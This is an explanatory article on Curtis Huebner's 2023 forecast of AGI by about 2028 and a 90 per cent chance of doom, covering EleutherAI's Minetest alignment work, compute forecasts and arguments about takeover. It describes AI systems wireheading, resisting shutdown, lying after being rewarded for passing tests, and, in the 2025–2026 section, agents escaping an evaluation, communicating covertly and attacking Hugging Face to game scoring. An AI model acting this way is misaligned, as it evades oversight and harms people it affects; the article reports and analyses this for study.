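# Curtis Huebner's 2023 case for short AI timelines and a 90 per cent chance of doom

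## The interview, Curtis Huebner and alignment work at EleutherAI

On 16 July 2023 Michaël Trazzi released an 89-minute interview on his podcast *The Inside View* with Curtis Huebner, then head of alignment at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. Huebner gave a median date of around 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a year later than his previous estimate, and put the probability of doom at 90 per cent. In the episode notes, Trazzi described AGI as "4-5 years away" and humanity as 90 per cent "toast".

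Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasters define it differently, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by years. Two months before the Huebner episode, Trazzi had explained a definition by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that includes a time limit, t. A system counts as "t-AGI" if it does better on most kinds of mental work than most experts who are given time t for each task. A system might therefore meet the definition for tasks that take an hour but not for tasks that take a month. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist, so a forecaster with a median of 2028 still sees a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive later or never. The probability of doom, often written p(doom), is a person's estimate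 of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Alignment, Huebner's field, is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. EleutherAI's *Alignment* page describes a slightly different aim, behaviour "consistent with human values and goals". A system might meet the first aim but not the second if it faithfully carried out the wishes of a user who means harm.

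The podcast's name is a term from forecasting. Trazzi quotes a definition on the podcast's introductory page, *About*, in which someone taking the inside view predicts from the details of a problem, while someone taking the outside view predicts from how similar past situations turned out. For example, a builder can estimate how long a house will take by adding up the weeks for foundations, walls and roof, which is the inside view, or by asking how long the last ten houses took, which is the outside view. Trazzi wrote that he wanted the podcast to give people somewhere to talk through their own inside views on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Huebner's two numbers are inside views because they express his own model of how AI will develop, so a listener who rejects part of that model has a reason to adjust them.

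Little is on record about how Huebner entered the field. According to Trazzi's chapter titles for the interview, Huebner taught himself deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, before he came to EleutherAI. Online he goes by AI_WAIFU. In March 2023 he published *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, the transcript of a talk by the researcher Steve Byrnes on the safety of brain-like AGI. It was the first instalment of a series that EleutherAI had started a couple of months earlier. In October 2024 he and Irina Bejan wrote a post for the EleutherAI blog, *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*.

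### EleutherAI's turn to alignment

EleutherAI began in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had not released for others to run. The group's paper *EleutherAI* (2022) reports that most early members came from outside academic machine learning and were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers in other fields. They met on Discord, a chat platform, and at first called themselves LibreAI. In *year one*, EleutherAI's first-anniversary retrospective, the founders call the effort a "little hobby project".

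Accounts differ on how much alignment mattered in those years. In the 2022 paper, members wrote that EleutherAI had focused on alignment and other AI risks "since its inception". Huebner made a more modest claim in *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, a post on the EleutherAI blog dated 3 May 2023. He wrote that many core members thought alignment important from the start, but that it "was not the primary focus", and that for a while the work was mainly discussion in one Discord channel while members built other things. The accounts are compatible if "focus" covers discussion as well as research. Huebner's is more useful because he describes how alignment's role grew. One channel became many, reading groups followed, and a large part of the leadership came to treat alignment as its central concern.

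By Huebner's account, the change also led all of EleutherAI's founders to leave and do alignment research full time, at OpenAI or at Conjecture. One of them, Connor Leahy, had led EleutherAI and by June 2023 was chief executive of Conjecture, an alignment company, according to the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Those who stayed kept both commitments. In its mission statement, EleutherAI calls large language models "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and objects to leaving decisions about them to the staff of a few companies.

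Huebner did not offer a plan for solving alignment, a field he called "very pre-paradigmatic" in the May post, meaning that researchers had not yet settled on common problems and methods. He thought progress tended to run in a loop in which someone proposes a strategy, someone else finds a counterexample, and the counterexample often exposes a flaw that nobody can repair. He therefore saw little sense in committing EleutherAI to one strategy, and preferred to choose projects by a few general criteria and change course as news came in. Volunteers and partners had to be enthusiastic. EleutherAI had to be better placed than anyone else to do the work, or the work had to be interesting or important and neglected. The project also must not increase existential risk on balance, and Huebner wanted to check this even for projects that promised a large gain in understanding alignment.

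He added that most of the group's recent effort had gone into interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He also named a second core problem, which he worked on himself.

### Alignment Minetest

Huebner said that any mechanism for aligning an AI, or for correcting it after release, is part of the agent's environment, so the agent can interfere with it. Researchers call an agent in this position embedded. The classic failure is wireheading, in which an AI system seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever a camera registers a clean floor could earn points by covering the lens with a photograph of a clean floor. Huebner suspected that more sophisticated ways of specifying values would run into similar trouble. He was worried about more capable systems,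 and conceded that, as of May 2023, his group had seen no such problem in any deployed system.

The related problem of corrigibility concerns an AI system's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down, though on the project page, EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest*, the team admits to having no complete definition. Corrigibility matters because if a system turns out to act against human values, people can still limit the damage, provided that the system does not resist. An agent trained only to collect reward has an incentive to resist, since it collects nothing once it is off.

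Alignment Minetest was Huebner's attempt to study both problems experimentally. It took up about 20 minutes of the interview, more than any other subject. The project used Minetest, an open-source engine for Minecraft-style games, in which the player walks through a world of blocks, breaking and placing them. On 8 July 2023, eight days before the interview came out, Huebner, Robert Klassert, Stepan Shabalin and colleagues described their software in *Minetester*, a post on the EleutherAI blog.

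Huebner and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing Minetest over Minecraft, which was already a good platform for other researchers. Minecraft is closed-source, so anyone who wants to modify it must first decompile it. The usual research environment, MineRL, is built on a Microsoft framework called Malmo, whose original version had not been updated in half a decade. In Minetest, researchers can inspect every component and rewrite the game's physics for a particular experiment. This kind of access is almost essential for studying tampering, because the experimenter must be able to place an agent's controls where the agent can reach them. The team also hoped eventually to put several agents, or agents and humans, into one world.

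Minetester adapts Minetest for reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards as it acts and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more probable. The team extended Minetest to send rewards to the agent's program and to advance in lockstep with the agent, which keeps the results of an action consistent. They also made the game run without a display and wrapped the system in Python, the language most machine-learning tools use.

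### Teaching an agent to break wood

The team's first experiment aimed only to train an agent to break wood. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they picked as one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms. The attempt failed completely. An untrained agent acts at random and seldom breaks a block, and the blocks it does break are hardly ever wood, so the algorithm gets almost no reward to learn from.

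Huebner and colleagues saw three possible solutions. The first was to reward exploration in general, so that the agent would eventually find wood by chance, but they knew of nobody who had made this work. The second was to have the agent imitate recordings of people playing, as OpenAI did with its Minecraft agent VPT. They chose the third, which was to make the task easier. They locked the digging command on, cut the remaining actions to a few camera movements and steps left, right and forward, and gave the agent a bonus for jumping. They also modified the game to shape the reward, which means rewarding progress towards the goal as well as reaching it. The modified game could reward the agent for having a tree in view, standing near one and breaking wood. With these changes, PPO learned the task.

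The trained agent left the bottom log of a tree in place, climbed onto it and broke logs higher up. The team counted this as an advanced technique. It may be one, but an agent that earns a bonus for jumping could also land on a log by accident and benefit from being there.

The second, more interesting half of the work was finding out how the agent did it. The agent's network is small. Its input is a short series of low-resolution greyscale frames from the game. Three convolutional layers, which sweep small filters across an image, feed two outputs, an "actor" that chooses the next action and a "critic" that estimates future reward.

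Huebner and colleagues started with artificial images rather than pictures from the game, and adjusted them step by step to push a chosen output as high as possible, a technique known as deep dreaming. Images that the critic rated highly showed little but a repeating pattern. Images that favoured a left or a right turn were somewhat more informative, because the regions that mattered lay in different parts of the screen. Trees look rough, so the team guessed from these images that the agent turns right when there is roughness on the right and otherwise turns left. They called the evidence for this "very flimsy", then tested the rule.

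The team tested the network on screenshots. Its steering output changed according to whether a tree was on the left or the right, across several kinds of tree and background, and it changed sign when the team mirrored a picture. That is good evidence that the network steers by something in the image. The most obvious candidate was brightness, since by day a tree is darker than its surroundings. So the team tried pictures taken at night, when trees are the brighter objects. A network that merely turned towards the dark side of the screen would have turned the wrong way, but this one still steered correctly, which ruled out brightness as the explanation.

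The team then looked for the mechanism inside the network. They assumed that single neurons stand for meaningful features, because the network's non-linear step acts on each neuron separately. In the first layer they found detectors for edges, light and darkness. In the second, most of the neurons they could interpret tracked the brightness of a patch of the image, and one responded fairly consistently to trees, but a large group responded to nothing the team could identify. The third layer also contained a tree detector. To check whether it affected steering, the team computed the gradient of the steering output with respect to that neuron, which measures how much the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The effect was strong and in the expected direction.

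That shows that the neuron influences steering, though a gradient measures only the effect of a small change, not how much of the behaviour depends on this one neuron. A tree detector is also not very surprising in a network whose designers could reward it for keeping trees in view. Huebner and colleagues had less success with the rest of the network. They reported diminishing returns from further analysis and wrote that they "were not able to fully understand it".

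This system was tiny and did one thing. OpenAI's VPT also starts an episode by walking to the nearest tree and chopping logs, but it then works towards a diamond pickaxe. According to *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of that agent, VPT has 250 million parameters and learned from 70,000 hours of human play, followed by more than 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning.

The Minetest team also had advantages that an overseer of a powerful AI might lack. They understood the game, had written the reward, and could watch whole episodes. Huebner and colleagues judged that working out what the policy ultimately does would have been significantly harder without these advantages. They also argued, more speculatively, that developers make systems as powerful as they can and only afterwards try to understand or align them, when they should design for both from the start. One failed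 attempt to explain one network is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it does illustrate that a team can get a network to work without knowing how it works.

The Minetest experiment did not test wireheading or corrigibility, and Huebner's 90 per cent confidence in doom was not based on its results. The agent could only look, walk, jump and dig, so it had no evident way to tamper with the code that computed its reward. EleutherAI described the project as being in its early stages and listed demonstrating corrigibility failures, and methods to prevent them, as a long-term goal.

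Huebner and colleagues announced that they would next record human players, so that agents could learn by imitation, and then build model-based agents, which learn to predict how their world responds to their actions. They hoped such agents would be easier to interpret, because more of the environment would be represented inside the network, where researchers can look for it. They did not expect this to work completely, since no model can represent the whole universe. In July 2026 the EleutherAI website still listed Alignment Minetest among the group's current projects.

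## The forecast of AGI by about 2028

Trazzi's "4-5 years away", counted from July 2023, means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This fits Huebner's median of about 2028, which he had earlier put at 2027.

Huebner's median does not show how widely he spread his probability over earlier and later dates. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a fuller forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045, so the middle half of his forecast covers 18 years. His most likely scenario has AGI arriving in about 2031, roughly three years before his median. Readers often miss these distinctions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and later had to explain that it had never been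 confident of AGI in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

Huebner's date of about 2028 is a median, meaning he thought AGI was as likely to arrive after it as before, so a single outcome can hardly refute it. Arrival in 2032 would be consistent with the forecast, but arrival in 2070 would be harder to reconcile with his reasoning, which started from computing power.

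### From training compute to a date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Trazzi's chapter titles show that he and Huebner discussed how much of it a dangerous model would need, but the titles give no figures. A forecaster using this method first estimates the training compute that a dangerous model requires, then estimates when some company or government will be able to afford it. The second step is easier because chip prices, chip speeds and budgets follow trends that outsiders can track. There is no direct evidence for the first, because nobody has knowingly trained such a model.

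The interview also took up the 400,000 H100s that Nvidia was turning out, then its leading chip for AI. What could they do together? The following calculation is an illustration, not Huebner's own. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of the peak, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

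400,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model at the time of the interview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the imaginary run some 60 times larger. A rumour about the hardware implies a similar figure. In a 2024 podcast interview (Metacast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*), the former OpenAI researcher repeated a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100. At roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, with the same utilisation and duration as above, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

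No laboratory could have carried out the larger run in 2023, because the chips went to many buyers. A company with a tenth of them could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about six times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Whether these numbers support a forecast of 2028 depends on how much training compute AGI requires. If the largest training run grows fourfold every year, starting from GPT-4 in 2022, it passes 10²⁷ FLOP in about 2025 and 10²⁹ in about 2028. In June 2023, a month before the interview, readers of Astral Codex Ten (2023) were debating a model of AI progress by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which human-level AI required 10³⁵ FLOP. The largest run would reach that level in about 2038 at the same rate of growth. Raising the threshold a millionfold, from 10²⁹ to 10³⁵ FLOP, therefore delays the forecast by about ten years if the growth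 continues. Spending alone could not sustain that growth, since 10³⁵ FLOP is about 80 million times the hypothetical run on 400,000 chips. Better chips and better algorithms would have to supply most of the difference.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, came up in the interview as a reason Huebner's compute estimate might be wrong. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to estimate the missing compute threshold.

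Each of Cotra's "anchors" is a biological quantity that might indicate how much compute training requires. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs by adulthood. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the computation that all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. A genome anchor uses the amount of information in human DNA to estimate how many parameters a model needs. Three more anchors assume a neural network that computes about as much per second as a brain, and extrapolate from existing systems to the training it would need. They differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Each lesson requires far more compute when feedback takes months instead of seconds.

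Cotra weighted each anchor, added projections for chip prices, algorithms and budgets, and arrived at a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, with roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2030. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra listed about five changes that shortened the timeline, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Her revised forecast gave at most a 15 per cent chance to something close to what Huebner, interviewed a year later, considered as likely as not.

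The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and GPT-4 had already exceeded the lowest about twentyfold without becoming AGI. Anyone who accepts the method therefore has to look to higher anchors, which start to make 2028 look early. There is a little evidence that brains are a sensible yardstick, but it is thin support for a forecast. According to a reader of Astral Codex Ten, Cotra observed that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive, but it is hard to know how to compare the impressiveness of a bee and a StarCraft player.

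Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, rejected the approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the consumption of one is a poor guide to that of the other. A simpler objection is that researchers will find better algorithms. The review of the debate reposted in *Moore’s Law* answers that Cotra's model already includes algorithmic progress. This is a good answer unless AGI requires a new kind of method rather than steady improvement. The reader who recalled the honeybee took that possibility seriously, and compared counting FLOP to predicting fusion power from progress in making magnets.

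Yudkowsky thought that AGI might well come sooner than Cotra's figures suggested. The reader accepted much of his argument but treated Cotra's date as a lower bound. Either could be right if the anchors do not measure the compute threshold for AGI. Cotra's report therefore gives more reason to distrust any precise threshold, including Huebner's, than to prefer 2040 to 2028.

### Takeoff with and without new chips

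Takeoff is the period after AGI in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the interview, Trazzi and Huebner contrasted a software view of takeoff with a hardware view. On the software view, better algorithms drive takeoff, and AI systems can invent those algorithms while running on existing chips. On the hardware view, progress needs ever more computation, so takeoff can go no faster than companies can build chips, data centres and power stations. They also discussed whether AI that fully automated AI research could cause a fast takeoff.

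A reader who debated Davidson's model on Astral Codex Ten doubted that an AI would gain much by rewriting its own code, since most progress had come from more compute and more data. Research also uses compute. If a team spends half its time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the team's speed, because the experiments would take as long as before.

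People who hold the software view can reply that the team would not need the same experiments, because researchers with better "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, get more out of each run. How much this would help is unknown. As Alexander points out, nobody has seen AI research done with far more talent than compute, and it "could fizzle out completely" or accelerate enormously.

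In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity". Erdil described this as a feedback loop in which better AI uses a fixed pool of chips more efficiently, which speeds up research and produces still better AI. The loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before running out, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence too weak for high confidence in this, and gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 per cent. He thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly after that.

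The best evidence on Kokotajlo's side came out in the same month. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR used an index combining scores on many tests. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index, and from October 2025 the rate rose to about 29. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also offered what it called a guess, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026.

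From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They stressed that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the imaginary team above, thinking and programming would have to go nearly six times faster to have that effect.

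METR's finding is strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but weaker evidence about takeoff without new chips, because Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. Erdil can accept the whole finding and still expect the feedback loop to stall once the supply of chips stops growing.

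### Huebner's date in 2023 and in 2026

Huebner's median of 2028 was early for 2023, but he was not alone. That October, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, a view he had first announced in 2011, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. AI researchers in general expected AGI much later. In a 2023 survey, their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human jobs. A reader cites the 2116 figure in a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*.

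By the end of 2026, a 2028 forecast for AGI was no longer unusual. The November update unanimously forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is more demanding than AGI, so the implied odds of AGI by then can hardly be lower.

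Legg's more recent forecasts concern "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he saw a 50 per cent chance of it by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that in November 2026 he put the chance before 2028 above 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. Legg expects "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI. If Huebner meant full AGI, Legg's forecast is still several years later than his.

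According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and in 2026 he expected it within two to three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

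Some informed people still forecast later dates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He previously gave a median of 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth above 5 per cent a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. The two medians are only roughly comparable because they are for different milestones.

Agreement among forecasters is less reassuring because their forecasts have been unsteady. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines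 Update*, changed little. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 times by November below 4 per cent. The forecast moved this far on one report, part of which is a guess, so it could move back.

Over the past year and a half, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to take early dates for AGI more seriously than most people did in 2023, though 18 months of results cannot establish when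 AGI will arrive.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Alexander also expects a delay, and gives only even odds that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of them. These delays don't count against Huebner's forecast, which was about when AGI would exist, because it could exist in 2028 while most hospitals and offices carried on much as before.

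Kapoor and colleagues make another argument that does bear on Huebner's date. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. METR's index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, so it could rise quickly while open-ended research improved much less. AGI would have to do both kinds of work, because it means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, one of the better current arguments against 2028 will become much weaker.

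## The 90 per cent estimate and the refusal to give up

AGI by 2028 would not in itself be a catastrophe, so Huebner's 90 per cent chance that humanity is "toast" needs a further argument about what happens once AGI exists. Trazzi's notes don't include a definition of "toast" or a date by which it would happen. The word suggests extinction, but many people who give a p(doom) also count a future in which humans survive and permanently lose control to AI. Huebner gave AGI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, so if doom comes from AGI, his 90 per cent estimate must cover a period that runs well past that year.

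Trazzi's chapter titles show that he and Huebner discussed the best counterarguments to the estimate, but the titles do not list them. Others have set out the case for doom and the objections to it in enough detail to test.

### From AGI to catastrophe

Kokotajlo made the whole case in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He expected AGI by about 2029, thought that competition between the United States and China would speed up development dangerously, and saw a takeover by misaligned AI as a plausible result. The case has four premises: AGI arrives soon, nobody has solved alignment by then, developers race ahead and deploy AGI anyway, and a misaligned system can take control.

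In 2026, Rob Wiblin argued against an early arrival of AGI, saying that the evidence of accelerating AI progress was less decisive than it looked and that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which weakens his objection. The arrival date also matters less than it seems to, because a late AGI would be just as dangerous as an early one if alignment research had made no progress by then, and even an early AGI would be safe if alignment turned out to be easy.

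Much therefore depends on alignment. When Huebner called the field "very pre-paradigmatic" on the EleutherAI blog in May 2023, he gave a reason to doubt that researchers would solve the problem in five years, though not a conclusive one, since engineers built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, has a more specific worry. In a Clearer Thinking (2025) episode, he described AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". Developers set up a training process that produces the behaviour, so nobody writes the system's goals down or can simply look them up. Huebner's team could not fully explain even a tiny network that chopped wood.

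The best objection to the 90 per cent estimate is that today's models pick up human values by learning from human writing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who says that training on human data yields something that "understands human values fairly innately now". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a similar view. But a system can understand human values without sharing them, as a con artist does. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that rewarding a system for appearing friendly will not make it stay friendly once its abilities reach far beyond the situations it trained on. That is a good reason to think alignment could fail, but an estimate of 90 per cent requires that it usually fails, which is much harder to show.

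Yudkowsky imagined how a company might come to deploy a system it had not aligned. Researchers warn their managers that a model might be planning to deceive them, but nobody knows what to do about it. The managers cannot be sure the warning is right, and their competitors are close behind, so they carry on. If the more careful companies did stop, he expected a less careful one to reach the same point about a year later.

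David Dalrymple, who until recently ran the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, thinks commercial pressure helps alignment. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he argued that a misaligned product does not sell, so companies have to limit the kinds of training that make models deceptive. This is true of faults that customers notice, but a model that behaved well until it was powerful would still sell. Dalrymple conceded that a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment, would be "a completely different story". He also thinks the chance of an agreement to slow the AI race has gone, partly because alignment is going well enough that each side now fears a rival's secret cheating more than its own AI.

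A familiar objection to the last premise, takeover, is that people can just turn the system off. This objection, discussed in the 2023 Clearer Thinking episode with Leahy, holds if people notice in time, the system has not copied itself elsewhere, and they can still do without it. The system may also resist being turned off, which is the corrigibility problem that Huebner's team hoped to study.

In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett questioned stories about a "single AGI" and "utopia vs. doom", and preferred to think about economic forces and many decentralised agents. A rogue system there would face rivals of similar ability. But those rivals would protect people only if enough of them sided with people, and they might find it easier to bargain with one another than with people.

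Doom could also come by slower routes than one system's sudden leap. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, the podcaster Liron Shapira puts the chance of "foom", abrupt and runaway self-improvement, at only 10 per cent. At least 40 of the 50 percentage points in his estimate of doom must therefore come from slower routes.

### How the framing moves the number

The usual way to put a number on such a case is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Suppose disaster requires five steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance of disaster is then 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so a person can be confident about every step and still think disaster only somewhat more likely than not.

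Suppose survival requires four independent things: researchers solve alignment, the leading company uses the solution, its competitors use it too, and nobody steals the system and misuses it. If each has a 56 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 0.56⁴, or about 10 per cent. This gives Huebner's 90 per cent chance of doom even though each requirement is more likely than not to be met.

The weak point is the assumption that the four requirements are independent. A world competent enough to solve alignment is probably also better than average at getting companies to use the solution. If the four requirements always succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival would be 56 per cent instead of 10. Reaching a 90 per cent chance of doom by multiplying the four premises of the case for it requires an average of about 97 per cent for each premise, and calling a field pre-paradigmatic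 does not justify that much confidence.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this multiplication with unusual care in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and can predict what gaining power would let them do. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps to estimate a risk of about 5 per cent by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent the next year. Later in 2021, Soares criticised the report and gave his own probabilities for the three-step version of the argument in its appendix.

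| Step, by 2070 (each given the ones before) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that people deploy disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

Soares thought even 77 per cent was a bit low, partly because of what he called the multi-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps tend to give each one a moderate probability. They forget that if the early steps happen, that is evidence that the later ones are likely too, and they leave out other routes to the same result. He has a point, but the fallacy does not explain the gap in the table. He and Carlsmith multiplied the same three steps but disagreed about how hard alignment is and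 what unsafe systems could do.

They disagreed much less about timing, which has little effect on the result. If Carlsmith had been certain that such systems would arrive, his answer would have risen from 5 per cent to 7. Someone who shared Huebner's timeline and Carlsmith's other views would still be far below 90 per cent. An early arrival leaves less time for alignment research, which should raise Carlsmith's other figures, but they would have to rise a great deal to bring the result to 90 per cent.

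AI researchers as a group are closer to Carlsmith. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the 2023 survey of their timelines, which had 2,778 respondents. Asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, respondents gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of about 16 per cent. The organisers asked a different set of respondents for the chance of the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The two medians cannot both be right, because the second question covers only some of the disasters in the first.

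The survey answers doubled when the question got narrower, so they are rough guesses, and most of the respondents do not study the risk for a living. Still, Huebner's 90 per cent was nine times the higher median, so he needed reasons that most of the field had not heard or did not accept.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating with one another, and that many of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This closely resembles wireheading, since the agents targeted the measurement as well as the task. The problem is no longer hypothetical, although Huebner's 2023 concession about deployed systems still technically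 holds because the agents were being tested.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that better precautions might have prevented the attack if OpenAI was reckless, but that the less reckless it was, the more frightening the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that both readings were partly right, and was grateful that the failure had appeared in an easily preventable form. He also saw that the incompetence gave everyone an excuse to dismiss it. The incident supports the premises that alignment is unsolved and developers are careless. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents were pursuing a score and people found out.

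Dalrymple, the most striking case on the other side, says his p(doom) was "in the 70s" in 2022 and had fallen to 5 per cent or a little less by July 2026. He had questioned new language models since GPT-2 to see whether they were becoming wise. He thought they were not until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to impress him. Most later models have seemed to him wiser still, though he considered two versions of Opus a step backwards.

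Dalrymple also has an explanation that does not rely on his impressions. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may start praising Hitler when asked about politics. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as two ends of one scale, so training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model worse in general, and training on good behaviour should make it better. He thinks OpenAI's o3 model lies because it was rewarded too much for passing tests, and deception is sometimes the easiest way to pass.

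The experiments with insecure code are real evidence that a pessimist in 2023 did not have. They suggest that misalignment will often be visible early and in many places at once, but they do not show that it always will be. Dalrymple calls the evidence from his own conversations with the models "radically empirical", meaning that he cannot pass it on, and says that listeners would be wrong to change their minds because of his conviction.

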